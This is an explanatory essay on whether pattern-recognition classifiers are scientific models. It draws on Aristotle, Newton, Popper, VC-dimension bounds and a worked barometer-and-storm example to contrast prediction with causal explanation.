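# Is pattern recognition a kind of scientific model building, and what does a classifier's label leave unexplained?

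## What a label, a scientific model and a reason are

Pattern recognition is the task of assigning cases to classes on the basis of measurements, such as sorting handwritten digits into 7s and 8s or tissue samples into diseased and healthy. It is also the older name of the engineering field that builds machines for this task, and that field is now largely the same as machine learning. Such a machine is called a classifier, and it outputs a label, which is the name of a class, sometimes with a probability attached. Scientists also predict from measurements, but they often use a model, which represents how some part of the world works. A good model also helps them see why a case turned out as it did. Is pattern recognition a modest kind of scientific model building, or a different activity that also aims to predict well? The answer affects what people who have to act on a label may infer from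 it.

### How a classifier arrives at a label

Loog (2017), in *Supervised Classification*, introduces the task of getting a machine to tell apples from oranges. An engineer could build a physiological model of each fruit, covering its cells, its chemistry and the laws that connect them, and then assign a new piece of fruit to whichever model fits it better. Loog then replaces the fruit with "foos" and "bars", objects the engineer knows nothing about, not even whether physiology or economics is the relevant science. The engineer can no longer build a physiological model, but can still make progress if someone supplies examples labelled with the correct names. The field calls learning from such examples supervised classification.

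The engineer first chooses what to measure. Each measurement is a feature, and a case with d features becomes a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. In *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) use the example of separating women from men by weight, height and waist size, so each person is a point in three-dimensional space. Two people with the same three numbers will get the same label, however else they differ. The choice of features therefore limits which cases the classifier can tell apart, before any learning starts. Duin and Pękalska, in *The Science of Pattern Recognition*, complain that work in the field very often neglects this choice.

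The next step is to collect labelled examples, in this case people whose measurements and sex are both on record. Training searches a family of candidate rules for one that fits these examples well. If the family consists of flat planes, a rule computes w₁ × weight + w₂ × height + w₃ × waist + w₀ and outputs "man" if the total is above zero and "woman" if it is not. The search adjusts the four numbers w. The points where the total is zero form a plane, the decision boundary, which cuts the space in two. To label a new person, the rule computes the total to find which side of the plane the person falls on. In a common variant, logistic regression, the total is the logarithm of the odds of one class against the other, so it also yields a probability. A total of 0 means even odds, and a total of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1.

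The training error is the share of the training examples that the finished rule labels wrongly. On its own it is a poor guide. A rule that just stores every example and looks up the answer will have a training error of zero, at least if no man and woman in the sample share the same measurements, and it will be useless for anyone who is not on the list. This is an extreme case of overfitting, which Corfield and colleagues illustrate with a very wiggly curve fitted to a handful of data points: nobody should expect it to predict the next point. Engineers therefore hold some labelled examples back during training and count the mistakes on those. The result, the test error, is an estimate of the quantity they care about, the probability that the rule mislabels a fresh case:

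ε = P(C(x) ≠ y)

Here C(x) is the label that the classifier assigns to a case with features x, and y is the case's true class.

That probability is relative to a source of cases. The standard theory assumes, usually implicitly, as Loog points out, that the examples are independent random draws from one underlying distribution and that the new cases come from it too. If the engineer knew this distribution in full, she could solve the classification problem by picking, for each x, whichever class is more probable given x. No other rule could have a lower error rate. Even this ideal rule, called the Bayes classifier, errs where the classes overlap, as they do if some men and some women have identical measurements. The rule uses only probabilities, so perfect success at classification, as the field defines success, doesn't require knowing what makes a person or a piece of fruit the way it is.

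### A model of an orbit

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, many scientific models represent a selected part of the world, which philosophers call the target system. One of the entry's examples is Newton's model of planetary motion, in which two perfectly uniform spheres, representing the sun and the earth, attract each other by gravity in otherwise empty space. The real sun and earth are not perfect spheres and are not alone in space, but for many purposes these differences matter little.

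For a circular orbit the mathematics is short. Gravity pulls a planet of mass m towards a star of mass M at distance r with a force of GMm/r², where G is a constant of nature. Holding the planet on its circle at speed v takes a force of mv²/r. Set the two forces equal, cancel m, and write the speed as the circumference divided by the period, 2πr/T. The result is

T² = 4π²r³/(GM)

Johannes Kepler had already found part of this relation in records of the planets' positions. He found that T² is proportional to r³ for the planets of the sun. With this rule alone, an astronomer who knows a newly found planet's distance from the sun can predict the length of its year. The astronomer can't do the same for a planet around another star, because the rule doesn't include the star's mass. Newton's law does include it, and predicts that a planet at the earth's distance from a star with four times the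 sun's mass would have a year half as long as ours. Doubling the planet's mass would barely change its year, as long as the planet is much lighter than the star, because m cancelled out. Rosen (2026) writes in *Newton’s Revolution* that Newton's law "explains why Kepler's patterns exist".

Both rules predict, but Newton's can also be used to work out what would happen if conditions changed. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of explanation around answers to these "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", as he calls them. The answers need not hold under all conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) uses gravity as an example of a law that holds across a wide range of masses and distances, although it fails where the effects of general relativity become important. The law for the pull of a stretched spring has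 a much narrower range, because a spring breaks if it is stretched too far.

Scientists also use the word "model" more loosely than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists phenomenological models and models of data. On a common definition, phenomenological models cover only the observable properties of their targets and posit no hidden mechanism. A model of data can be a smooth curve through the cleaned-up observations of a planet's path. Machine-learning engineers call almost any trained classifier a model. Even Loog, under the heading "Learning, not Modelling", describes the learned rule as a different type of model. In the loosest of these senses, a classifier is a model in little more than name. Philosophers disagree on the harder question of whether it is also a model in the stricter sense of a representation that people use to predict what a system will do, explain it, and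 work out what would happen if it changed.

### Knowing that and knowing why

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle distinguishes understanding a fact from understanding the reason for it, using the planets as an example. Planets do not twinkle, and what does not twinkle is near, so planets are near. Aristotle accepts this as a proof that the planets are near, but it does not give the reason, because a steady light does not make a planet near. Reversing the argument gives the reason for a different fact, that planets do not twinkle. They do not twinkle because they are near, and near things do not twinkle.

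Inferring that a light is near because it is steady is in effect using a classifier with one feature. An observer records whether each light in the night sky twinkles and labels the steady ones "near". If Aristotle's premise is true, the labels will be right, and the observer will know that a given light is near. But if asked why it is near, the observer can only answer that it doesn't twinkle, which is a reason to believe the label but doesn't explain the planet's position.

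Aristotle also says that people ask whether something is so before they ask why. Once they have found that the sun is eclipsed, for example, they begin to ask the reason. The moon is eclipsed because the earth blocks the light, and Aristotle adds that an observer standing on the moon would not need two inquiries, since the fact and the reason would be plain at the same time. If a classifier sorted photographs of the moon into "eclipsed" and "not eclipsed" without error, its users could find out whether the moon was eclipsed in any photograph they had, but the labels would not help them find out why.

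Duin and Pękalska similarly concede that their own field, pattern recognition, can name the right class with high probability "without having built a proper understanding". They think researchers who want more than this will have to take an approach like Lev Goldfarb's, which aims to learn the structure of a concept from the structures of its examples, though they judge his programme very ambitious. For many purposes, the name of the class is enough. A postal sorting office can sort mail by recognising that a digit is a 7, without a theory of handwriting. Corfield and colleagues add that with data of very many dimensions, such as the pixels of a photograph, researchers often have to settle for a method that only tells classes apart.

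### Two proposed differences

Corfield and colleagues, including Vapnik, a founder of the mathematical theory of learned classifiers, point to two differences between classification and science.

One is the data environment, the conditions under which data reach the learner. The theory of learned classifiers mostly deals with passively recorded data, and its guarantees concern further data from the same source. The philosopher Karl Popper instead had in mind a scientist who deliberately looks for a theory's weak points. For example, one hypothesis might be that some plane separates the women from the men without error. A woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist fits it, and so does a man of 70 kg and 170 cm with a 90 cm waist. A follower of Popper would then look for a woman of 80 kg and 180 cm with a 100 cm waist. Finding her would refute the hypothesis, because the three people lie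 on a straight line with the man in the middle, and no plane can have both women on one side and the man on the other. An engineer who waits for cases to come in might not meet her for years, and could properly report a low error rate in the meantime.

Seldin and Schölkopf (2013), in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, draw the same contrast between active refutation and passive learning, but only as one possible explanation of why Popper's ideas and learning theory differ in their technical details. They find somewhat closer relatives of Popper's ideas in a branch of machine learning where the learner picks a case and requests its label. Machine learning can therefore involve active data gathering. Scientists also sometimes rely on data gathered passively, as Kepler did when he worked from records rather than experiments on the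 planets. The contrast therefore seems to describe only the usual practice in each field.

The other proposed difference is that a scientific model gives a reason for its result and a classifier does not. Corfield and colleagues write that an excellent classifier of digits or faces "embodies no theory" of the things it sorts, apart from the assumption that they come in separate classes. Newton's model gives an astronomer the length of a planet's year and the quantities it depends on, while a classifier gives its user a label and perhaps a probability.

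These differences can occur separately. An engineer can select the training cases skillfully and still get labels without reasons, and a theorist can explain data they did nothing to obtain. Accuracy does not distinguish pattern recognition from scientific model building. People rely on an astronomer's eclipse forecast in much the same way as they rely on a well-tested classifier, and Corfield and colleagues expect the similarities between scientific and machine learning to lie in how far the predictions can be trusted.

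### A barometer and 1,000 days

In an example with invented numbers, someone keeps a weather diary for 1,000 days. Air pressure is low on 200 days, and 180 of those bring a storm. It is normal on the other 800, and 20 of those bring a storm. Low pressure helps cause storms, and it also lowers the needle of a barometer on the wall. The barometer is imperfect, and its needle reads low on 190 of the low-pressure days and 40 of the normal ones. Unlike a planet's steady light, which is an effect of the planet's nearness, the needle's fall is neither a cause nor an effect of the storm. Low pressure is a common cause of both, so holding the needle down by hand would not change the weather.

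The diary-keeper uses the needle as the only feature and "storm" or "no storm" as the label. Of the 230 days with a low needle, 172 had a storm; of the other 770 days, 28 did. The better guess is therefore "storm" when the needle is low and "no storm" otherwise. This rule is right on 172 stormy days and 742 calm ones, 914 in all, for a training error of 8.6%. Forecasting calm weather every day would have been right on 800. The 86 mistakes are 58 false alarms and 28 missed storms, which the error rate weights equally, although they would not matter equally to a sailor. A single feature with only two values leaves little room for overfitting, so the rule should score similarly on another 1,000 days from the same climate.

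Air pressure plays no part in the rule. The full counts, with the days split by pressure as well as by needle, are these:

| Air pressure | Needle | Storm | No storm | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 171 | 19 | 190 |
| Low | Not low | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Normal | Low | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| Normal | Not low | 19 | 741 | 760 |
| All days | | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

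## Deciding whether a classifier counts as a scientific model

The barometer rule forecasts storms without referring to air pressure. It could still count as a very small scientific model, because it describes a regularity in the weather and its predictions could fail. Classification would then be a special case of model building. Alternatively, the rule and a meteorologist's model may be different kinds of thing that happen to share a use, or the two activities may overlap, so that some classifiers are scientific models and many are not. A few writers instead treat science itself as a kind of pattern recognition, in which a meteorologist does the same kind of work as someone who keeps a weather diary, but with better instruments.

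The overlap view fits the arguments best, but it is of little use until someone specifies which classifiers count as scientific models, and most of the disagreement is about that.

### Induction and overfitting

The simplest argument for treating classification as model building is that both are induction, reasoning from a limited number of observations to cases nobody has observed. In *Reliable Reasoning*, Harman and Kulkarni treat the philosophical problem of induction as partly a question about how reliable a method is, measured by the percentage of errors to expect from it. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind learned classifiers, studies this expected error rate. On this approach, the question of why anyone should trust a law of nature is much the same as the question of why anyone should trust a classifier that reads digits.

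Pattern recognition and scientific model building share the problem of generalising from past cases to new ones, but that doesn't make one a kind of the other. Duin and Pękalska point out that a cat finding its way home and a bee finding a flower also generalise in this way, and few people would say that the cat has a scientific model of its neighbourhood. Corfield and colleagues accept that training a classifier may be inductive learning, but add that the term then covers far more than the laws and models that philosophers of induction used to study.

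A related argument starts from overfitting, since scientists and engineers both have to distrust a hypothesis that fits the data too easily. An astronomer who can keep adding circles upon circles can reproduce almost any recorded path of a planet, so a good fit is weak evidence about where the planet will be next month. Likewise, a plane can separate the men from the women in any group of four people plotted by weight, height and waist, unless the four points lie in one plane, so a perfect score on four people is no evidence that the classifier will work on others. In Duin and Pękalska's example using measurements of iris flowers, a classifier with curved boundaries did worse than one with straight boundaries when it had few examples of each species, but it caught up as the number of examples grew.

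This likeness is useful, but it concerns how far to trust a hypothesis's predictions, not what the hypothesis is about. Corfield and colleagues note that learning theory deals with a theory's probable accuracy and avoids any notion of its probable truth. For example, a diary-keeper who took the barometer rule to mean that falling needles cause storms would be wrong about what causes them but would still predict the weather correctly on 91% of days.

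### Theory that goes in and theory that comes out

A stronger argument is that classifiers seem free of theory only because people supply the theory before training starts. Someone decided how much wind counts as a storm, chose to record the needle's readings, and wrote the labels in the diary.

Two mathematical results support the claim that learning needs such decisions. One is the Ugly Duckling Theorem of Satosi Watanabe, an early theorist of pattern recognition. Suppose there are two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C. Each property picks out the group of birds that have it, and there are eight possible groups, counting the empty one. Two groups contain both A and B, namely {A, B} and {A, B, C}. Two also contain both A and C, namely {A, C} and {A, B, C}. Counted by shared properties, the duckling is as similar to a swan as the swans are to each other, and the same is true for any number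 of birds. To find the swans more alike, someone has to decide that some properties matter more than others.

The other result is David Wolpert's No-Free-Lunch Theorem, which states that all classifiers do equally well on average over all possible classification problems. Suppose four of five cases have labels and the fifth could belong to either of two classes. Any method that guesses the fifth label is right under one possibility and wrong under the other. Duin and Pękalska conclude that nobody can generalise from examples without some background knowledge.

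Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues from similar premises that no use of machine learning in science is free of theory, because machine learning is a method of induction and induction needs background assumptions, whether or not its users state them. Andrews's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the folded shapes of proteins. Its designers supplied it with comparisons between related proteins, because parts of a protein that vary together in evolution may touch when it folds. They also wrote chemistry into the loss function, the score that training is meant to lower, so that predictions with impossible bond angles were penalized. AlphaFold outputs atom positions rather than a class, so it is a better example of what theory can contribute to machine learning than of what an ordinary classifier contains.

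Andrews uses a common way of studying gene activity as a cautionary example. Biologists compress measurements of thousands of genes in each cell into a flat, coloured map, then read the clumps as meaningful groups of cells. Supporters recommend the method for relying on data rather than human hypotheses. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape whose structure they already knew. They could not recover the shape from the map, which also contained groupings that the original did not have. This is good evidence that ignoring one's assumptions leads to bad science, but weaker evidence that building an accurate predictor requires knowing the subject.

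Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that people can and often do. They agree with Andrews that scientists need the theory of their field to use a trained model, but deny that engineers need it to build one. They compare machine learning with the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who have it, and R who have recovered or died. In its standard form, the number of infected people changes at the rate

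dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

The first term counts new infections, which depend on contact between infected and susceptible people, and the second counts people who recover or die. Epidemiologists get the form of the equation from what they know about contagion and use data mainly to estimate β and γ. The equation also applies to situations nobody has recorded. It implies, for example, that vaccinating half the susceptible people would immediately halve new infections.

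Termine and colleagues imagine an engineer who has trained a network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. To detect arthritis in knees, she retrains the same network on knee scans and perhaps adjusts a few settings. She doesn't need to consult a theory of brains or knees. Engineers used to need experts to choose features, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, but many newer networks compute their own features from the pixels. Ratti (2026) points out in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that this makes it hard to check whether the features reflect anything the discipline considers relevant.

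Part of this dispute comes from the word "theory". Andrews uses it for any domain knowledge or conceptualisation of the subject, so deciding what to measure already involves theory. Termine and colleagues also include a field's vocabulary and background assumptions, but they ask whether the person who builds the predictor has to use them. They admit that theory gets into the data through the people who collect and organise it, which they call "theory-infection", but they don't count collecting and organising data as part of model building. This exclusion is the least convincing step in their case, because somebody with medical knowledge had to decide which knees had arthritis, and the engineer could not have trained the network without those labels.

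Andrews is therefore right that people who know the subject contribute to a classifier. But this doesn't make the classifier a scientific model, because the theory used to make a thing may not be available to anyone who uses it. The maker of a barometer needs to know a good deal about air pressure, but none of that knowledge is in the rule "if the needle is low, forecast a storm". When Corfield and colleagues deny that a good classifier embodies a theory of what it sorts, they are describing what the classifier contains, not how it was made. Their example is a classifier that separates gene-activity readings associated with different diseases. Medical researchers chose the diseases and built the instruments, yet a doctor could have every number in the trained rule and still not know how any of the diseases works.

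### Describing a class and telling classes apart

Corfield and colleagues call science generative learning and contrast it with discriminative machine learning. These terms also mark a division within machine learning, which Loog sets out. A discriminative classifier estimates the probability of each class given the features, P(y|x), directly. A generative classifier estimates how common each class is, P(y), and how the features are distributed within each class, P(x|y). It then combines them using Bayes' rule. For a day with a low needle, the rule is

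P(storm | low) = P(storm) × P(low | storm) / [P(storm) × P(low | storm) + P(calm) × P(low | calm)]

In the weather diary, P(storm) is 0.2, and the needle was low on 86% of the stormy days and 7.25% of the calm ones. Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.86) / (0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.0725) = 0.172/0.230 ≈ 0.75

A discriminative method can skip these steps. It uses only the 230 days with a low needle, counts 172 storms among them, and also gives 0.75.

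The methods have to agree when there is only one feature and it has two values. With many features they can differ, because a generative classifier usually needs an assumption about the shape of each class. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, assumes that the cases in each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same spread. Loog advises that engineers who are unsure of such assumptions may be wise to estimate P(y|x) directly. An accurate description of the classes can improve the labels, but he adds that a classifier with a wrong one may still perform well. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a generative classifier has described its classes correctly.

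A generative classifier still contains more than a discriminative one. The diary-keeper can use it to simulate realistic days, making each day stormy with probability 0.2 and then drawing a needle reading from the percentages for that class. It also stores the frequency of storms as a separate number, which the diary-keeper can replace after moving somewhere stormier. The diary-keeper therefore seems able to use it to answer a question about what would happen if conditions were different.

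Suppose the diary-keeper moves to a valley where air pressure is low on half of all days instead of a fifth. Low pressure still brings a storm 90% of the time and normal pressure 2.5% of the time, and the barometer works as before. Storms now come on about 46% of days. The diary-keeper replaces 0.2 with 0.46 in Bayes' rule and concludes that a low needle means a 91% chance of a storm, but the true chance is 86%.

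The error arises because the 86% and 7.25% from the old diary were not fixed facts about storms and needles. They depended on the mix of days. In the old valley, one storm in ten came at normal pressure, when the needle is rarely low. In the new valley it is about one in 37. The needle is therefore low on 93% of stormy days, and also on 13% of calm days, because more of the calm days have low pressure. A model that includes air pressure gets the new valley right. There, a low needle means low pressure 95% of the time, so the chance of a storm is

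0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.025 ≈ 0.86

This model works because the numbers it reuses describe how the atmosphere produces storms and how the instrument responds to pressure, and neither differs between the valleys.

So being generative does not make a classifier a scientific model. A generative classifier describes what the cases of a class look like, but not necessarily how they come about. Bayes' rule converts P(x|y) into P(y|x) whether storms lower barometer needles, the needles cause storms, or something else causes both. Corfield and colleagues' contrast between generative science and discriminative machine learning is useful only if "generative" means more than it does in Loog's definition.

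Some generative classifiers have that extra content. Loog's imagined engineer builds a classifier from two scientific models, one of the physiology of apples and one of the physiology of oranges. If the models are right, the engineer can also work out what would happen to an apple that ripened in the cold. The physiology, rather than the ability to sort fruit, makes this kind of classifier the clearest example of one that is also a scientific model.

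### A hypothesis about what a class is

The computer scientist Lev Goldfarb sets a much more demanding standard. In *On the Concept of Class and Its Role in the Future*, he argues that machine learning offers at best classification without a concept of class. If every object is a point in space, a class can only be a bounded region. The engineer has to choose a family of boundaries with nothing about the class to guide the choice, and a slightly bent boundary would often work just as well. After finding a boundary, the engineer knows almost nothing new about the class.

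Goldfarb wants a representation that specifies how to construct the members of a class, and he proposes describing objects by their "formative history". For a handwritten 7, this might be a stroke to the right followed by a slanting stroke downwards. Someone with that description could write new sevens and explain why a writer who shortens the top stroke produces something like a 1. The description would also be a claim about the world that could turn out to be false, and Goldfarb thinks any scientific model must make such a claim. He is unimpressed by the reply that present methods work, because people designed written characters to be easy to tell apart. He finds little of scientific interest in a machine that learns to do this from a very large training set.

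Goldfarb's standard suits some classes better than others. He complains that present methods allow arbitrary classes such as bachelors and large stones, and these seem to lack a common history that would explain membership. Yet people often need to sort things into such classes. A sailor wants to know which days will have dangerous winds, whatever produces them. Goldfarb has described what a scientific model of a class should contain, but a classifier can do its job without being such a model. His programme was also far from practical use when Duin and Pękalska reviewed it in 2007. They called it a breakthrough, but thought that mathematics was not yet developed enough for it.

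### Whether science is pattern recognition

People expect the sun to rise in the east because it always has, and popular accounts of science sometimes present all scientific prediction as a more careful version of this. The Evolving Thoughts blog post *Pattern recognition neither deduction nor induction* describes scientists as using the perceptual pattern recognition that evolution gave them. Duin and Pękalska come close to the same view when they describe science as, in the end, a brief explanation that summarises observations through abstraction and generalisation, which are also the abilities they attribute to pattern recognition.

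Their main thesis, though, is that research into pattern recognition can be a science, because people who build recognition machines learn something about the ability to recognise. They compare this to the development of aircraft, in which engineers who gave up on flapping wings and tried fixed ones learned how flight works, not only how birds do it. The thesis could be true even if no classifier were a scientific model, just as engineers can learn about flight from an aeroplane that isn't a theory of flight.

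Whether science is pattern recognition depends on what "pattern" means. If any regularity that a person can grasp is a pattern, then Newton's law of gravity is one, and science is pattern recognition by definition. But engineers use "pattern recognition" to mean sorting cases into classes, and science plainly includes more than that. Newton had to introduce the mass of the sun, which was not among the measurements in Kepler's records, and a force that nobody had observed directly. By contrast, the traditional systems that Duin and Pękalska describe search through transformations and classifiers that their designers specified beforehand.

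Scantamburlo (2013), in *Philosophical Aspects in Pattern Recognition Research*, quotes Watanabe's remark that all work in the field tacitly assumes an "Aristotelian view" of the world. On this view, the world consists of separate objects with fairly stable attributes, and some of these attributes, the features, determine an object's class. This is a theory of sorts, which qualifies the claim that classifiers embody no theory. But the same theory applies to digits, diseases and storms, so it can't explain anything specific to one of them.

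Scantamburlo also collects reasons to doubt that the world is like this. William James argued that a property essential to a thing for one purpose may be inessential for another. Darwin's work undermined the idea of species with fixed natures. Popper thought that physics made real progress only after physicists stopped asking what things essentially are. If these critics are right, a science that only sorted objects by their fixed attributes would have missed much of what biology and physics have found. Recognising a pattern is often how an inquiry begins. The 37steps blog post *Plato and Aristotle* describes many scientific papers as reporting observations that still need an explanation.

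### Predicting and explaining as different aims

Statisticians have argued about a similar division within their own field. In a 2001 essay, Leo Breiman described two cultures of statistical modelling. Members of one assume that a particular kind of random process produced the data and estimate its parameters. Members of the other treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well on new cases. Breiman thought that his profession had relied far too heavily on assumed processes. He argued that if the assumed process imitates nature poorly, conclusions drawn from it are about the model rather than nature.

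David Cox and Bradley Efron published replies alongside Breiman's essay. Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions quite different from those that produced their data, as with the barometer in the new valley, and that this requires some understanding of the process. Efron replied that the purpose of science is to open black boxes and understand what is inside. Breiman's argument still holds in part, because a mechanism that predicts badly is a doubtful explanation, but an algorithm can predict well without having found the mechanism.

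Galit Shmueli sharpened the division in 2010 by arguing that the best model for explaining can differ from the best model for predicting, even when the data are the same. In an invented example, a fertiliser adds exactly 1 kg to the yield of a plot. The farmer knows the average yield without it, and individual plots vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 kg. She estimates the effect from ten treated plots and uses her estimate to predict the yield of another treated plot. Her expected squared error is 25 from the natural variation plus 25/10 from the uncertainty in her estimate, or 27.5 in total. A neighbour who wrongly assumes that the fertiliser does nothing predicts better, with an expected squared error of 25 + 1² = 26. The farmer's predictions become better than his only if she treats more than 25 plots.

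Termine and colleagues cite both statisticians to support their view that machine learning is continuous with predictive modelling and differs from modelling that aims at explanation. But aims are an uncertain guide to what a particular object is. They observe that a linear regression can count as traditional statistics if an expert helps to fit it, and as machine learning if an optimisation procedure fits it. The resulting lines could be identical, and anyone who had only the line would have to judge it by what it represents and how it holds up when conditions change.

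### What remains once "model" has a fixed meaning

Some of the disagreement disappears when people state what they mean by a model. Termine and colleagues compare trained machine-learning models with phenomenological models. They find that neither kind describes a hidden mechanism, and that the two have other features in common. People build both from measurements, make adjustments that no theory dictates, and use the results to predict rather than explain. One of their examples is a group of classifiers that scored genetic mutations from 0 to 1 by how likely they were to cause cancer. The designers had to choose the score at which to call a mutation dangerous, and usually did so for technical rather than biological reasons.

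If phenomenological models count as scientific models, a classifier trained on scientific measurements can be one too, and classification in science becomes a special case of model building after all. With a stricter meaning the answer changes, as the weather example shows:

| What "model" means | Barometer rule | Generative classifier using the needle | Model that includes air pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
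| A rule that fits data and predicts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A description of how the data in each class are distributed | No | Yes | Yes |
| A representation of what produces the cases | No | No | Yes |

Loog calls a learned rule a different type of model, while Corfield and colleagues say that discriminative methods do without a model of the data. They are using different rows of this table, so they could still agree about every classifier.

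No definition can settle the question left by the last row, because the answer depends on the particular classifier. A large network might have picked up structure its designers never put in, and researchers have run experiments to look for this. A model built from physiology might contain false physiology. Good predictions under familiar conditions don't settle the question. In the first valley, the generative classifier and the model with air pressure both give a 75% chance of a storm when the needle is low. Someone who recorded only needle readings and storms there could keep the diary for another thousand days without learning which of the two would fail in the second valley.

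## Checking how the data were gathered

Two models that agree in one valley may disagree in the next, so an accuracy figure is of little use unless its user knows where the training cases came from and whether the new cases come from the same place. Corfield and colleagues identify this data environment as one of two differences between classification and science.

### The guarantee for cases from one source

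Learning theory offers a guarantee that few scientific theories can match. If every case, in training and in use, is drawn independently from one fixed source, the error rate on new cases will probably exceed the training error by no more than a calculable margin. That margin depends on the number of training cases and the flexibility of the family of rules that training chooses from.

The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and his colleague Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way, for at least one placing of the points. Suppose each straight line in a plane labels the points on one side "man" and those on the other side "woman". Three points in a triangle can be labelled in eight ways, and some line produces each of them. With four points at the corners of a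 square, no line can put one diagonal pair on one side and the other pair on the other. Other arrangements of four points also have labellings that no line can produce. The VC dimension is therefore 3 for lines in the plane, and it is 4 for planes in the space of weight, height and waist size.

The VC dimension can differ from the number of adjustable numbers in a rule. Corfield and colleagues mention rules that label a point x by the sign of sin(bx), where b is the only adjustable number. A large b makes the wave oscillate fast enough to match any labelling of suitably placed points, however many there are, so the VC dimension of this family is infinite.

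In one standard form, the guarantee says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n]

where ε is the probability of mislabelling a new case, h is the VC dimension and n is the number of training cases. Suppose an engineer fits a plane to the measurements of 10,000 people and sets δ at 0.05. The numerator is 4 × (ln 5,000 + 1) + ln 80, or about 42.5. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of about 0.065. If the plane mislabels 5% of the training sample, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that it will mislabel at most 11.5% of new people from the same source. With only 100 people the margin would be 0.49, which is almost useless.

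Balduzzi, in *Falsification and future performance*, explains why an inflexible family has a better guarantee. Suppose someone plots 20 people by weight and height. There are 1,048,576 ways to label 20 points with two classes, and straight lines can produce at most 382 of them. Any other labelling would have refuted the claim that a line separates the men from the women, so a line that fits all 20 has passed a severe test. With four people, lines can produce 14 of the 16 labellings, so a perfect fit is very weak evidence. Balduzzi shows that a bound of this type tightens as the family rules out more labellings. Even data that nobody chose can therefore put a hypothesis at risk, so the contrast with Popper is less sharp than it first looks.

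The formula is of little use for large neural networks. Their VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to the number of adjustable weights, and a network may have millions of weights but only thousands of training cases. Even when h equals n, the margin is about 1.3, which is above the highest possible error rate of 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. Yet such networks often do well on new cases. One possible reason, discussed in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022), is that the training procedure tends to settle on fairly simple rules, although the family contains very complicated ones. The VC dimension doesn't reflect this tendency because it describes the whole family.

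An engineer can still get a guarantee for a network by testing it on cases held back from training. For a finished network and 10,000 held-back cases, the probability that the true error exceeds the test error by more than 1.2 percentage points is at most 5%, however many weights the network has. But this holds only if the held-back cases are independent draws from the source that the network will meet in use. A good test score is no evidence that they are, because the calculation assumes it.

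A test set can fail to be independent of the training data in ways that are easy to miss. In October 2026, *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* described a classifier for rare neurological diseases that made no errors on its internal test set. The researchers had removed exact duplicates but had no patient identifiers, so neighbouring slices of one person's brain could have ended up in both the training and test sets. In that case, a classifier that recognised the person would have scored as well as one that recognised the disease. The researchers warn against treating the result as a test on new patients.

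### Popper's dimension and the search for hard cases

Popper also defined a dimension for theories, the largest number of observations that can never refute the theory, whatever they turn out to be. Two people can never refute the claim that some line separates the women from the men, but three can, if they lie in a row with a man between two women. Popper's dimension for lines is 2, while the VC dimension is 3. Corfield and colleagues make the same point about planes with their example of a 60 kg woman, a 70 kg man and an 80 kg woman. With 1,000 features, the VC dimension rises to 1,001, while Popper's stays at 2.

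The two numbers differ because the VC dimension depends on the arrangement of points that is easiest for the hypothesis to fit, while Popper's depends on the hardest. Popper may have been careless. Corfield and colleagues note that nobody can measure three people as lying exactly in a row, and that the two dimensions coincide for lines once measurements have some error. Popper also gave the theory that all planets move in ellipses a dimension of five, although three positions in a straight line would refute it. On their more charitable reading, he had an active researcher in mind. That would explain why he counted a theory as more falsifiable when it covers more cases, since the researcher has more places to look. The VC dimension can only stay the same or rise when there are more places to put points, so by that measure covering more cases never makes a hypothesis easier to refute.

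A random sample shows how often a classifier will be wrong on ordinary cases, but finding out whether its rule is true requires a deliberate search for cases where it fails. Suppose a classifier is always wrong about a type of case that occurs once in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, though the reported error rate will still be almost exactly right. A tester who suspects the weakness can find it quickly by looking for such cases. But if the tester collects 100 difficult cases and the classifier fails on half of them, that doesn't mean it will fail on half of the cases in ordinary use.

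Buchholz and Raidl argue that training a neural network is a process of falsification, since each step rejects one setting of the weights for another that fits the examples better. This fairly describes how training discards rules. But the examples were gathered before training began, and no step in training adds further ones, such as the woman of 80 kg.

Other methods let the learner request labels for examples it chooses. Seldin and Schölkopf compared these requests, known as membership queries, with Popper's ideas. Queries can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which an alloy melts, and can label any sample "solid" or "liquid". If it tests the midpoint and keeps halving the remaining range, ten tests locate the melting point to within one degree. If the temperatures are random, it needs about 2,000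 tests to do as well on average.

### Holding the needle down

Now suppose that a child ties the barometer's needle down for 1,000 days. The weather is the same as before, with 200 stormy days. The rule "if the needle is low, forecast a storm" now forecasts a storm every day and is right only on the 200 stormy days, so its accuracy falls from 91.4% to 20%. A rule that forecasts a storm when the air pressure is low is right on the 180 stormy days with low pressure and the 780 calm days with normal pressure, so its accuracy is 96%, as it would have been before the child tied the needle down.

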